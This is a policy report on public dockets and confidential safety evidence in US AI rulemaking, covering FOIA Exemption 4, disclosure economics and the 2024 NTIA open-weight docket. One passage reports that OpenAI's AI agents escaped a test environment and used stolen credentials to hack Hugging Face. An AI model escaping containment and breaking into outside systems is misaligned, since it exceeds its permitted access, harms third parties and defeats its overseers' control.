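# Public dockets and confidential safety evidence in AI rulemaking

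## How public dockets work and when agencies may withhold a comment

A public docket is the open file in which a US federal agency posts a notice on a policy question and the comments it receives. Most dockets are on Regulations.gov, a public government website. Agencies have used them to gather evidence on artificial intelligence, including how dangerous advanced AI models are and which safeguards work. Some of this evidence is in unpublished test results and incident records held by the companies that build the models. Yet in notices on AI policy, agencies often warn that they will post whatever they receive and tell commenters to leave out confidential information. The law on whether an agency must run its docket this way is different for a proposed rule than for a less formal request for views.

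The material at issue is mostly confidential business information (CBI), which is commercial or technical information that its owner keeps private and asks an agency not to publish. The fullest official overview of how agencies handle CBI is *Protected Materials in Public Rulemaking Dockets* (2020), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure and issues non-binding advice. The overview also covers personal information, but not national security information.

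### From the Federal Register to the decision

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute, sets out the main procedure for making binding rules. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must describe the proceedings, cite the agency's legal authority and give the proposed rule or describe the issues involved. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. A company that wants to comment then submits its "written data, views, or arguments", usually by email or through Regulations.gov or the agency's own website.

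Comments do not normally go online at once because most agencies do at least some screening first, ACUS found. Christopher Yoo and Kellen McCoy, who contributed to the research behind the ACUS recommendation, described a range of practices in The Regulatory Review's *Transparency and Privacy in Public Rulemaking Dockets* (2021). Some agencies did not look for protected material at all, while others had thorough procedures and used staff, contractors or AI tools. In a survey of selected agencies, a majority of respondents reported leaving personal information or CBI out of their public rulemaking dockets 10 to 20 percent of the time. This shows that withholding is an ordinary part of the work, but the figure combines personal information, such as home addresses, with trade secrets and other CBI, so it gives no separate rate for CBI or for safety evidence.

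An agency can withhold a passage by redacting it and posting the rest of the comment, but its officials still have the passage. ACUS distinguishes the public docket from the "rulemaking record", which includes everything people submitted during the comment period and any other material the agency considered. Evidence can therefore be missing from Regulations.gov even though the people writing the rule have read it.

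Once the comment period closes, the agency must consider the relevant material before it and publish a concise general statement of the rule's basis and purpose. In most cases it must publish the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court, where judges work from an administrative record that is separate from the public docket.

### Requests for information

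To issue a request for information (RFI), an agency publishes a notice, sets a deadline and opens a docket, much as it does for a proposed rule. The docket is often on Regulations.gov, which also hosts non-rulemaking dockets. But in an RFI, the agency asks for facts or views without proposing a binding rule. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, calls its version a request for comment. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) lists RFIs, along with focus groups, as ways of getting feedback "other than the notice-and-comment process".

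Section 553 requires an agency to consider comments and explain the outcome in a rulemaking, but its text does not extend either duty to a request for information (RFI). On that wording, an agency may study the responses to an RFI closely, skim them, or use them in a report without answering any of them. An RFI also has no proposed rule whose supporting data the public could demand to see. If the agency later proposes a rule and relies on the responses, the rulemaking duties apply from then on.

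Some government actions that change behaviour also fall outside notice-and-comment procedure. The notice requirement does not normally cover general statements of policy or rules of agency procedure, and none of section 553 applies to matters relating to grants and contracts. The contracts exemption matters for AI because the federal government buys a lot of software and can set terms for suppliers through purchasing policy.

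### Why the data behind a rule must be public

People can comment usefully on a technical rule only if they can see the data behind it. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, based a legal duty on that idea in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set emission limits for new and modified cement plants, including a ceiling of 0.30 pounds of particulate matter per ton of material fed to the kiln. The agency published a background document with its proposal, heard from more than 200 commenters and adopted the limits in December 1971. In March 1972 it issued a supplementary statement, in which the agency relied mainly on EPA tests of existing plants to show that manufacturers could meet the limits.

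The manufacturers objected that they never had a proper chance to examine those tests. According to Brooker's *Taking the Path Less Travelled* (2016), the EPA did not disclose the location, technique and outcome of at least one test during the comment period, and released the details only in mid-April 1972. The court ruled that an agency may not base a rule on poor evidence, or on evidence whose critical parts are "known only to the agency", and sent the standard back to the EPA. The agency had also responded inadequately to technical criticisms, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). ACUS describes the resulting duty as an ordinary requirement to publish the critical information underlying a proposed rule, including studies, data and methods.

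The cement tests were the EPA's own, but rulemaking is harder when the critical data belongs to a company that submitted it in confidence. One official complained to Yoo and McCoy that businesses now often claim confidentiality for everything they submit. Regulators can then struggle to justify publicly the rule they think best, because the law limits their reliance on undisclosed material. When agencies do rely on it, The Regulatory Review reports, members of the public respond with records requests and lawsuits. ACUS deliberately left this problem out of its recommendation. In a rulemaking, confidential evidence can therefore inform officials but provide only weak support for the rule they write. An agency using an RFI to learn about a subject is freer to use such evidence because it has no rule to defend.

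The duty has critics. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear licensing, the Supreme Court held that section 553 sets the maximum procedure that courts may generally impose on agencies making rules. Section 553 does not require agencies to disclose underlying data. The D.C. Circuit kept applying *Portland Cement* anyway, and when it did so in 2008, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the doctrine stood on a "shaky legal foundation". Brooker agrees and suggests that people who want the data could instead file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the statute that lets anyone ask for agency records. Because FOIA exempts business secrets, an agency might then be able to base a rule on confidential data that outsiders had no right to see. ACUS still treated *Portland Cement* as the ordinary rule in 2020.

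### What Exemption 4 protects

Under FOIA, a comment that an agency keeps off the docket is still a government record. A journalist or competitor can request it, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. For company information, the usual one is Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person outside the federal government. A Department of Justice guide collects the case law.

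Courts have read "trade secret" narrowly here. The D.C. Circuit limits the term to a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device with a direct link to production. In a dispute over airbags, it held that the finished product's features and performance were not trade secrets. By the same reasoning, a developer would probably have trouble claiming a model's safety test score as a trade secret, though the model's training method might qualify.

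Most disputes therefore concern the broader category of confidential commercial information, which is generous to companies. Records count as commercial if the submitter, even a nonprofit, has a commercial interest in them. The D.C. Circuit treated health and safety reports from the nonprofit Institute for Nuclear Power Operations as commercial because disclosure could materially affect the fortunes of its member utilities. An industry body's reports on AI incidents would be rather similar.

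Other submissions have fared worse:

- General Electric gave the EPA documents in support of a cheaper plan for dredging the Hudson River. A federal court in New York held in 2003 that the agency had not shown them to have any intrinsic commercial value, even though the company had money at stake.
- Scientists' research designs in federal grant applications were not commercial, the D.C. Circuit held in 1974, because the government had offered no evidence that the scientists were engaged in trade. A later court did find a commercial interest where a professor had filed patent applications and founded a company.
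- A district court in Washington ruled in 2013 that potential damage to a company's reputation does not by itself make information commercial.

These cases leave an academic AI researcher in a weaker position than a company. A university team that has found a way around a model's safeguards may have no commercial interest of its own in the finding. Exemption 4 can protect information about someone else's business, so the developer's secrets might still qualify. But the exemption does not protect an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published, solely because publishing it would be dangerous.

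### The change in 2019

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *National Parks* (1974) set the leading test of "confidential" for 45 years. Commercial information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get necessary information in the future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. In *Critical Mass* (1992), the same court limited that test to information that companies had to provide. It adopted an easier standard for information they gave voluntarily, which let the government withhold anything the submitter did not customarily release to the public.

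The Supreme Court discarded the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about retailers' data held by the Department of Agriculture. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning and held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Private treatment is always necessary, but the Court did not decide whether the assurance is too, because the department had long promised the retailers secrecy in its regulations.

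Varadarajan (2024) argues in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* that the decision has made it easier for firms to hide damaging information from journalists and watchdog groups investigating health risks, environmental harm and failures of agency oversight. She also points to two later appeals court decisions whose readings of the exemption could soften this effect.

The change probably matters less for comments in an AI docket than for mandatory filings, because comments are voluntary and *Critical Mass* had already freed voluntary submissions from the competitive-harm test. The question the Court left open could even work against a commenter, since an agency that announces it will post everything has told commenters that their submissions will not be confidential. A promise of confidentiality puts the submitter in a much stronger position. ACUS notes that both the agency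 and the submitter may rely on such a promise as a defence against compelled disclosure, and that agencies often make these promises to encourage companies to submit information.

FOIA exemptions normally allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. Exemption 4 is different because the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, bars federal employees from disclosing business information without legal authority. According to the Department of Justice, nearly every court to consider the question has found that the Act covers the same information as Exemption 4. If a confidential attachment qualifies for the exemption, the agency generally must withhold it unless another statute or a regulation authorises release.

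Under Executive Order 12600, issued in 1987, agencies notify a business before disclosing confidential commercial information it has submitted, so that it can object. If the agency still decides to release the information, the business can sue to block it in a reverse-FOIA suit, as Boeing and McDonnell Douglas have both done against the Air Force. This procedure offers little to a company that has put the same information in a comment open to the public, because the information is usually no longer confidential.

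### Losing protection by filing in the open

Information stops being secret when it is published, and sometimes as soon as its owner consents to publication. In a case about the design of an aircraft first built in 1935, one appeals court concluded that documents are no longer secret under Exemption 4 once their owner lets the government lend or release them to the public. The owner had later withdrawn its permission, and the court upheld protection, but only because the requester had not disputed that a withdrawal could restore secrecy. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, requesters can also defeat a trade secret claim with examples of actual public disclosure. After *Argus Leader*, the same problem arises for commercial information generally, because an owner who shares it freely cannot claim to keep it private.

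A company that pastes unpublished test results into a comment form, under a notice saying that all comments are public, may lose the ability to protect those results anywhere else. It has more room to argue against waiver if it filed them by mistake. ACUS says waiver depends on the information and how it reached the agency, and it distinguishes a company's deliberate filing from an accidental one or a filing by a third party. It advises agencies to let people request the removal of material they included inadvertently, but removing material from a website does not retrieve copies that others have already made. In Yoo and McCoy's survey, only six agencies reported an established process for challenging disclosure, and four reported one for challenging withholding.

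### Whether an agency must post every comment

No general statute on dockets requires an agency to post every comment in full. The closest is section 206(d) of the E-Government Act of 2002, which moved rulemaking dockets online. ACUS's *Improving Access to Regulations.gov's Rulemaking Dockets* gives the Act's purposes as greater access, accountability and transparency, and more public participation by electronic means. Section 206(d) covers "all submissions under section 553(c)" and other material that an agency's rules or practice place in a rulemaking docket. Agencies must post this material online only "to the extent practicable", which each agency determines in consultation with the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The provision does not mention RFIs. Since section 553(c) concerns rulemaking, the natural reading is that responses to a free-standing RFI fall outside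 the requirement.

The APA does not itself require agencies to post comments. Section 553 requires them to give people a chance to submit comments and to consider them. *Portland Cement* requires agencies to disclose the critical data behind a proposed rule, which is much less material than all the comments they receive.

White House policy goes further than the statutes. In a May 2010 memo, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs within OMB told agencies that OMB "expects" them to post public comments and submissions on Regulations.gov in a timely manner (OIRA, 2010). The memo gives agencies a strong reason to post by default, but it is an executive instruction that the White House can revise without Congress, and it cannot override the Trade Secrets Act.

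ACUS's survey of the law fits this reading. Some laws require disclosure, some require withholding, and some leave agencies substantial discretion. For agencies that promise confidentiality, ACUS's advice includes having commenters file two copies, a full one for the agency and a redacted one for the public. An agency that had to post every word it received could not lawfully do this.

An agency thus chooses whether to post everything, and for an RFI it has almost complete discretion. It can promise secrecy only for the parts of a comment that a FOIA exemption covers, since a FOIA request will reach the rest. Yoo and McCoy (2021), in *Privacy vs. Transparency*, describe agencies caught between duties to disclose and duties to protect. Sorting the material takes staff time and legal judgment on each document. An agency that posts everything and tells commenters to remove their secrets before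 filing avoids most of that work, but it has no record of what they removed.

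## Why labs, startups and researchers leave evidence out

When an agency tells commenters to remove their secrets, the commenters decide what counts as a secret. A team that tests models for biological risks worries about publishing instructions for causing harm, while its employer's lawyers worry about a lawsuit. Knowing what each commenter could lose by publishing helps to predict what they will leave out and whether a promise of confidentiality would change their minds.

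### What publication would cost

Who holds each kind of evidence is an inference from how companies build and test AI models, not a survey finding.

| Evidence | What publication could cost | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as training methods and unreleased test results | Rivals copy the method or learn where the product is weak | Frontier developers and startups |
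| Information hazards, such as details of biological or cyber tests | Someone uses the details to cause harm | Frontier developers, outside evaluators, academic and security researchers |
| Legal exposure, such as incidents and near misses | Lawsuits, investigations and bad press | Developers and the businesses that deploy their models |
| Third-party secrets, such as customer data and work under non-disclosure agreements | Breach of contract and lost customers | Startups selling to businesses, cloud providers, evaluators and consultants |
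| Employees' own knowledge of a company's risks | A job, and perhaps a career in the industry | Current and former staff |

A developer can have several reasons to withhold the same document. Suppose it hires a contractor to find out whether a model helps novices grow a pathogen. The contractor's report lists the prompts that worked, which is an information hazard. It also gives the rate at which the safeguards failed, which a plaintiff could use in court, and the contract may forbid the contractor to publish any of it. Once the developer has removed all this, it can say little in its public comment except that a test took place.

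A startup may worry more than a large lab does that rivals will copy what it discloses. A frontier developer's lead rests partly on computing power and customers, which nobody can copy from a comment. A startup may have one good technique and little else, and a bigger competitor that read about it could soon reproduce it. Legal costs are also harder for a startup to afford. Checking a comment line by line costs a firm of 20 people about as much as a firm of 5,000, and the small firm probably has to pay an outside lawyer to do it. A single lawsuit over a disclosed incident could use up its funding.

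In some ways a large lab has more to lose from disclosure than a startup, since it has more users, probably more incidents and more money for plaintiffs to seek. But Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) argue in *Seeking Truth for Power* that firms in regular contact with a regulator have stronger reasons to be open about awkward facts, because they need the regulator to believe them next time. That gives a large lab, which deals with agencies all the time, a reason to be open that a startup commenting only once doesn't have.

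### The economics of disclosure

Economists have studied a similar choice faced by a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it or keep quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, keeping quiet does not work. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by speaking up. Once they do, the silent average drops to 2.45, and the next group has a reason to speak. This process, called unravelling, continues until silence signals the worst possible grade.

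An agency would hardly need to demand safety evidence if labs with mediocre results filed them in the public docket to keep officials from assuming something worse. Labs would do this only if disclosure did not harm them, the evidence was verifiable and everyone knew they had it. Officials would also have to notice when a lab left evidence out and count that against the lab.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure. Let *x* be how good the evidence makes a company look to the agency, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Filing costs the company *c* on the same scale, which covers legal review and whatever rivals gain. The agency cannot see unfiled evidence, so it gives each silent company the average *x* of all silent companies.

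If every company below some threshold *T* stays silent, the average among the silent companies is *T*/2. A company at the threshold does equally well by filing or staying silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. Only companies above that threshold gain by filing.

| Cost of filing, *c* | Companies file if *x* is above | Share that file | Average of the silent | Average of the evidence filed |
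|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 or more | No one files | 0% | 0.5 | None filed |

The true average is 0.5 whatever the cost. At a cost of 0.3, an official who reads only the docket sees evidence averaging 0.8, because the missing evidence is less favourable. This is worse than having a smaller sample, because more comments from the same kind of company would not correct it. If a large lab faces a cost of 0.1 and a startup 0.3, and the agency judges each group separately, the docket will also contain twice as large a share of the labs' evidence as of the startups'.

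In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, some companies stay silent even when filing is free, because the agency can't be sure they have any evidence. Suppose results are again spread evenly, and a quarter of companies have run no test but can't prove that they haven't. The agency has no reason to think these companies are worse than average, so a company with bad results can stay silent and be taken for one of them. Companies with evidence stay silent if their results fall below √*p*/(1 + √*p*), where *p* is the share of companies with no evidence. When *p* is a quarter, this threshold is one third. Half of all companies then stay silent, and half of those have nothing to file.

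Smith suggests using the cost explanation where outsiders clearly know that a firm has the information, and Dye's where they do not. The cost explanation therefore suits frontier developers that publicise their testing programmes, while Dye's suits startups, whose testing outsiders know less about. The two can also interact. Coglianese and colleagues note that a firm may prefer not to look for information that would bring pressure for expensive changes, in which case the missing evidence was never created.

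An agency's instruction to leave out confidential information makes silence even harder to interpret. A lab that files no test results may have bad results, or it may have done as the notice asked. Officials cannot fairly rate it lower for its silence, so most of the pressure to disclose disappears. In the example, an agency that treats every silent company as average, at 0.5, will hear only from companies above 0.5 + *c*, where *c* is the cost of disclosure. When *c* is 0.1, the share of companies that file falls from 80% to 40%.

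By the same arithmetic, secrecy can achieve only so much. Suppose a company's filing cost is 0.3 and two thirds of that comes from fear of rivals. An agency that accepts a confidential copy cuts the cost to 0.1 and doubles the share of companies that file, from 40% to 80%, provided it still treats silence as a bad sign. The worst fifth of the evidence stays out. If the agency treats silence as neutral, even free and perfectly secret filing attracts only the better half, because the remaining companies fear the agency's own reaction. Two-copy filing doesn't address that fear, but use protection, a promise not to punish or sue people over what they report, does. Aviation regulators have experience with it.

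These models assume that disclosure costs the same whatever the news, a common criticism of Verrecchia's version, whereas an incident report probably exposes its author to more legal risk than a reassuring test does. That difference would keep still more bad news out of the docket. But the bias towards favourable evidence is a tendency and will have exceptions. Disclosing good news can hurt a firm when competitors can use it, and Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms disclose only middling results. A lab that has found a cheap and effective safeguard might keep it quiet for this reason. Managers of public companies also release bad news more often than the theory predicts, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid being sued for hiding it.

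### Silent industries and flooded agencies

In the models above, each company decides alone. Coglianese and colleagues treat silence as something a whole industry has to maintain, because a regulator can often use a fact about one firm's technology to write rules for all of them. In their two-firm example, each firm gets a payoff of 10 if both stay silent. If only one reveals what it knows, that firm gets 8 and the other gets 0, and if both reveal, each gets 6. Mutual silence is the best outcome for both and should hold as long as each trusts the other.

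Suppose B would gain from regulation, perhaps because it can comply more cheaply. Its payoff from speaking alone rises to 11, and if both speak, A gets 4 and B gets 6. B now does better by speaking, whether or not A speaks. A can foresee this, so it speaks too and gets 4 instead of 0. A firm that only suspects its rival has B's payoffs may also decide to speak first.

In the 1970s, when makers of aerosol products were resisting a ban on chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) propellants, S.C. Johnson announced that it would remove CFCs from its products, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants 20 years earlier and used CFCs in only a small fraction of its range. An AI developer that already pays for strict safeguards may likewise welcome a rule that makes its rivals pay too. It would then disclose more evidence than the average developer, though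 that evidence would tend to support the rule it wanted.

Companies that break ranks with their industry to help regulators risk retaliation. A former vice president at a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after his firm cooperated with regulators, competitors tried to hold up some of its new construction. Confidentiality lowers this risk by hiding who said what. Coglianese and colleagues therefore prefer telephone calls and private meetings for obtaining adverse information. They consider formal hearings and written comments poor ways to get it, since these bring in "only information that the parties want regulators to receive". In a study they cite by William West, agencies changed 16 proposed rules before issuing them. New empirical information from public comments substantially influenced only one of the changes, while informal political processes accounted for 14.

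The paper concedes that private contact also makes it easier for industry to capture its regulator. It argues that agencies should weigh the risk of bias against the risk of ignorance, and accepts that the critical information behind a rule must still appear in the rule's public justification. This analysis gives reason to expect gaps in public AI dockets, but officials may still know the missing facts, because a lab's staff may discuss with them in person what the lab leaves out of its comment.

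Companies may withhold safety evidence even when the law requires them to disclose it. The Toxic Substances Control Act required companies to give the EPA certain studies of toxic substances or face fines of up to $25,000 a day. When the agency later waived penalties for firms that came forward, it received 11,000 old studies that companies had not disclosed. Some companies said the rules had been ambiguous until the EPA issued new guidance, so fear of punishment may not explain why all of the studies were withheld. Still, the EPA offered companies relief from its own penalties, which keeping the studies secret from competitors would not have provided.

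The opposite worry is that companies tell agencies too much. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how a well-funded party can gain control over a rule by submitting more technical material than anyone else can process. She calls this information capture, which can happen unintentionally. Agencies must consider the comments submitted in a rulemaking, but the law doesn't limit their length or charge the sender for the staff time they take up. Wagner contrasts this with appeal courts, which cap the length of briefs. As the file grows, public interest groups run out of money or expertise and drop out. Officials are then left with a mass of detail from one side, which can credibly threaten to sue.

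The two accounts are compatible, since a company can overwhelm an agency with favourable studies and marginal details while leaving out the one result that would hurt it. Wagner herself counts secrecy among the burdens that some participants impose on others. Her mechanism is probably weaker in an RFI, where the agency has no duty to answer each submission and there is no rule to challenge. A study of 40 federal AI dockets offers a way to test for it. The mechanism still complicates the case for accepting confidential evidence, because outside groups already struggle to check what companies file in public and could not check a confidential annex at all.

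### Researchers inside the labs

The employees who know a model's failures best may also have the least protection if they write about them. They usually owe their employer confidentiality, and a public comment carries their name unless they file anonymously. Colleagues may still recognize who wrote an anonymous comment if it is detailed enough to be useful.

Researchers accused of mishandling sensitive information can lose their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling such information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further detail.

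In July, OpenAI had revealed an incident in which a large group of its AI agents got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job.

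In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety.

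It is unclear from the public accounts who is right, and the reported dispute involves an outside evaluator and other companies, not a comment to a federal agency. Still, either version would give a colleague reason to be careful. If OpenAI's account is correct, the company dismisses people who mishandle sensitive information, and submitting unpublished results in a federal comment would be an obvious example of that. If the researchers are correct, employees can be dismissed even for contact they consider part of their job.

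A confidential docket would not remove this risk, because Exemption 4 protects the company's information but not the person who hands it over. Nuclear regulation has separate protections for employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) prohibits nuclear facilities and their contractors from firing or penalising workers who report violations to it. Coglianese and colleagues add that the NRC bars employers from putting "no-talk" provisions in settlements of employment disputes.

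### Inferring what is missing

Nobody can count comments that were never written, but one can look for evidence left out of a filed comment by comparing it with everything its author had published or given to government by the day of filing. For an AI developer, this might include research papers, safety reports for new models, patent applications and testimony to Congress. The comparison should cover only material that answers the agency's questions, and should treat evidence linked in the comment as disclosed.

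Tobacco companies had no wish to help regulators prove facts that the companies had themselves disclosed to get patents. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was trying to show that manufacturers deliberately controlled the nicotine in cigarettes. Its laboratories spent weeks on tests that turned up nothing useful. But the companies had boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine in their patent applications, and Coglianese and colleagues report that these applications helped the FDA build its case. The Supreme Court later ruled that the agency had no authority over tobacco products, but the patent evidence was still informative.

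When a lab's comment leaves out a test result, the significance of the omission depends on where else the result appears. If the lab had already published it, secrecy cannot explain the omission. The lab may have thought the result irrelevant or preferred not to draw attention to it, and officials could have found it themselves. If the lab had given the result to another agency in confidence, the government has it even though it isn't in the docket, but the officials who wrote the notice may never have seen it.

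Later publications can reveal more. Suppose a developer files a general comment in March, then in September publishes the results of a test it finished in January. The evidence existed but was still private when the developer commented. This is close to direct proof that the developer withheld the evidence, but it doesn't show why, since the company may have been waiting to check its results.

The method can only produce a minimum, because undisclosed studies in a company's own files leave nothing to compare. The EPA learned how many studies it had been missing only when companies handed over the 11,000.

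## The NTIA docket on open-weight models, 2024

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.6 required NTIA to consult the public about open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, and then report to him on their risks and benefits. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024. A central question was whether the government should restrict the release of weights.

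A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. The order covered only "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and are good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example in the definition is helping non-experts make biological weapons.

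Because NTIA was preparing advice and not a binding rule, it was freer than most regulators to learn from evidence it could not print.

### The notice and its instruction

NTIA published its request for comment on February 26, 2024, and accepted comments for 30 days, until March 27 (Federal Register, 2024). It asked commenters to leave out "information of a confidential nature, such as sensitive personal information or proprietary information". It said all comments were part of the public record and would generally be posted unchanged on Regulations.gov. The instructions offered no way to send a confidential copy.

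Yet on several of the subjects NTIA asked about, the best evidence was likely to be private:

- which evaluations can show the risks or benefits of releasing a model's weights
- which storage practices a developer needs to keep weights from getting out by accident
- whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public, how reliably and at roughly what cost
- how long open models take to match closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps to itself
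- whether governments or other groups could use open weights in new ways to create security risks

A commenter could partly answer all of these questions from public sources. On storage, a frontier developer could recommend access controls in general terms, but a full account of how it guards its own weights would be proprietary and useful to a thief. A detailed answer about new ways to cause harm would be an information hazard. The question about regaining control of released weights is probably the exception, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep sharing them, so nobody has a good method to keep secret.

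Without private data, commenters gave different answers on how fast open models catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used benchmark scores to estimate a lag of about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI estimated that open models were six months to a year behind OpenAI's closed models. Stability AI, which releases open models, calculated that the gap had shrunk from about 28 months to between eight and ten. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible.

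The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, suggested asking developers about their models' performance and release plans, but warned that they "may not have the will or obligation to provide such information". None of the answers that NTIA quotes on this point came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which knew how advanced their unreleased models were.

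### Who answered

Published counts of the comments differ. NTIA (2024) announced on April 5 that it had received 332 and repeated that figure in its report. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 after removing duplicates, so six duplicates would account for the difference. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362 without explanation.

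The higher number may be a running total from Regulations.gov, which can include submissions that an agency never posts, for reasons such as duplication. The 30 extra comments are therefore not evidence that NTIA received confidential material and withheld it.

Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University who studies how governments consult the public on AI, sorted the comments by sender:

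| Sender | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutes | 25 | 8% |
| Nonprofits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business and trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

Firms are the most likely to hold unpublished test results, but few of the 30 firms could have had results from training a frontier model. The Open Source Initiative summarises comments from companies including Uber, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). At most a handful of comments could have contained such results, which are the evidence that matters most here, so the large number of comments is a poor measure of how much NTIA learned.

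Of the 241 individual commenters, 81 were anonymous, a proportion that Aaronson calls extremely large. Some gave a job instead of a name, including an employee of an AI company, which would fit a fear of losing a job over a public comment. But Aaronson did not investigate why people withheld their names, and many of the anonymous commenters expressed strong support for open-source systems.

NTIA asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions. Most commenters concentrated on one or two, and Databricks, a data and AI company, was among the few organisations to answer them all. The unanswered questions are poor evidence that commenters withheld information, because NTIA had told them they need not answer everything, the deadline was short, and Aaronson thought some people found the questions confusing.

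### Whether NTIA used the comments

Aaronson mainly criticizes NTIA for not responding to the comments it received. She writes that the agency "did not include any details about the public response in its final report". But NTIA cites more than 40 commenters by name in the report's endnotes, often with a quotation and a page number. A single endnote on the report's method quotes 17 of them, including Microsoft, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce.

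In at least one place, NTIA also argued with a commenter in the main text. OpenAI had described cutting off state-backed hackers who were misusing its closed models, which it could do because it controlled access to the models. NTIA reported this, then pointed out that the hackers had chosen closed models. Adversaries might therefore keep using closed models even when open ones are available.

Elsewhere in her paper, Aaronson makes a narrower criticism that holds up better. She says that NTIA barely referred to the comments and did not show how they had influenced its recommendations. Many of the endnotes simply list commenters who agree with a statement in the text, so a reader cannot tell which comments changed anyone's mind. When Aaronson tried to ask, NTIA staff agreed to a discussion in October 2024 and then cancelled it. As with any request for comment, the agency had no legal duty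 to explain itself.

The best sign that the docket influenced NTIA concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what already exists. On March 21, 2024, six days before the comment deadline, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had already learned the importance of measuring it. NTIA then built its report around the idea and wrote that commenters generally agreed with this approach. But *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) had recently set out a marginal-risk framework, and both commenters and NTIA cited it. The docket may have shown officials that the idea had wide support, but they could have found the idea without the docket.

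### What companies and biosecurity researchers filed

The passages that NTIA and Aaronson quote show only part of the evidence in the comments. The table sorts those passages by what they contributed. Engine is a nonprofit that speaks for startups on technology policy.

| Commenter | New safety data | Published work or public facts | Argument or assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Its action with Microsoft against state-backed hackers | Keeping weights private let it reduce risks that it discovered after release |
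| Google | None | Research on reducing gender bias in BERT, an older open language model | Open models help safety research |
| Meta | None | None | Officials should compare open models with closed ones and with older technology |
| Engine | None | None | Open models cut startups' costs, and rules should depend on how people use AI |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | None | Users' retraining of Evo, an open biology model | A developer's choice to leave out dangerous capabilities is not final |

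NTIA chose most of these passages to support its own points, so the full comments may have contained new data even though the column is empty. Neither Aaronson's discussion nor the Open Source Initiative's selection includes a comment from Anthropic, but the company may still have filed one.

OpenAI's example comes closest to evidence from inside a lab. The company said that hackers working for several governments had abused GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. It argued that it could not have stopped them if the weights had been public, because they could have run the models on their own hardware.

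The example in OpenAI's comment was not new. OpenAI and Microsoft had announced the operation on February 14, 2024, twelve days before NTIA published its notice. OpenAI probably also had records of how it detected the accounts and how much the models had helped them. NTIA would have learned more about the value of closed access from those records than from the bare example. Publishing them would also have shown hackers how to avoid detection, so they were a good candidate for a confidential filing. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have filed them.

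On July 23, 2024, a week before NTIA released its report, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which small teams planned fictitious chemical or biological attacks. Teams with both the model and internet access did not do significantly better than teams with internet access alone.

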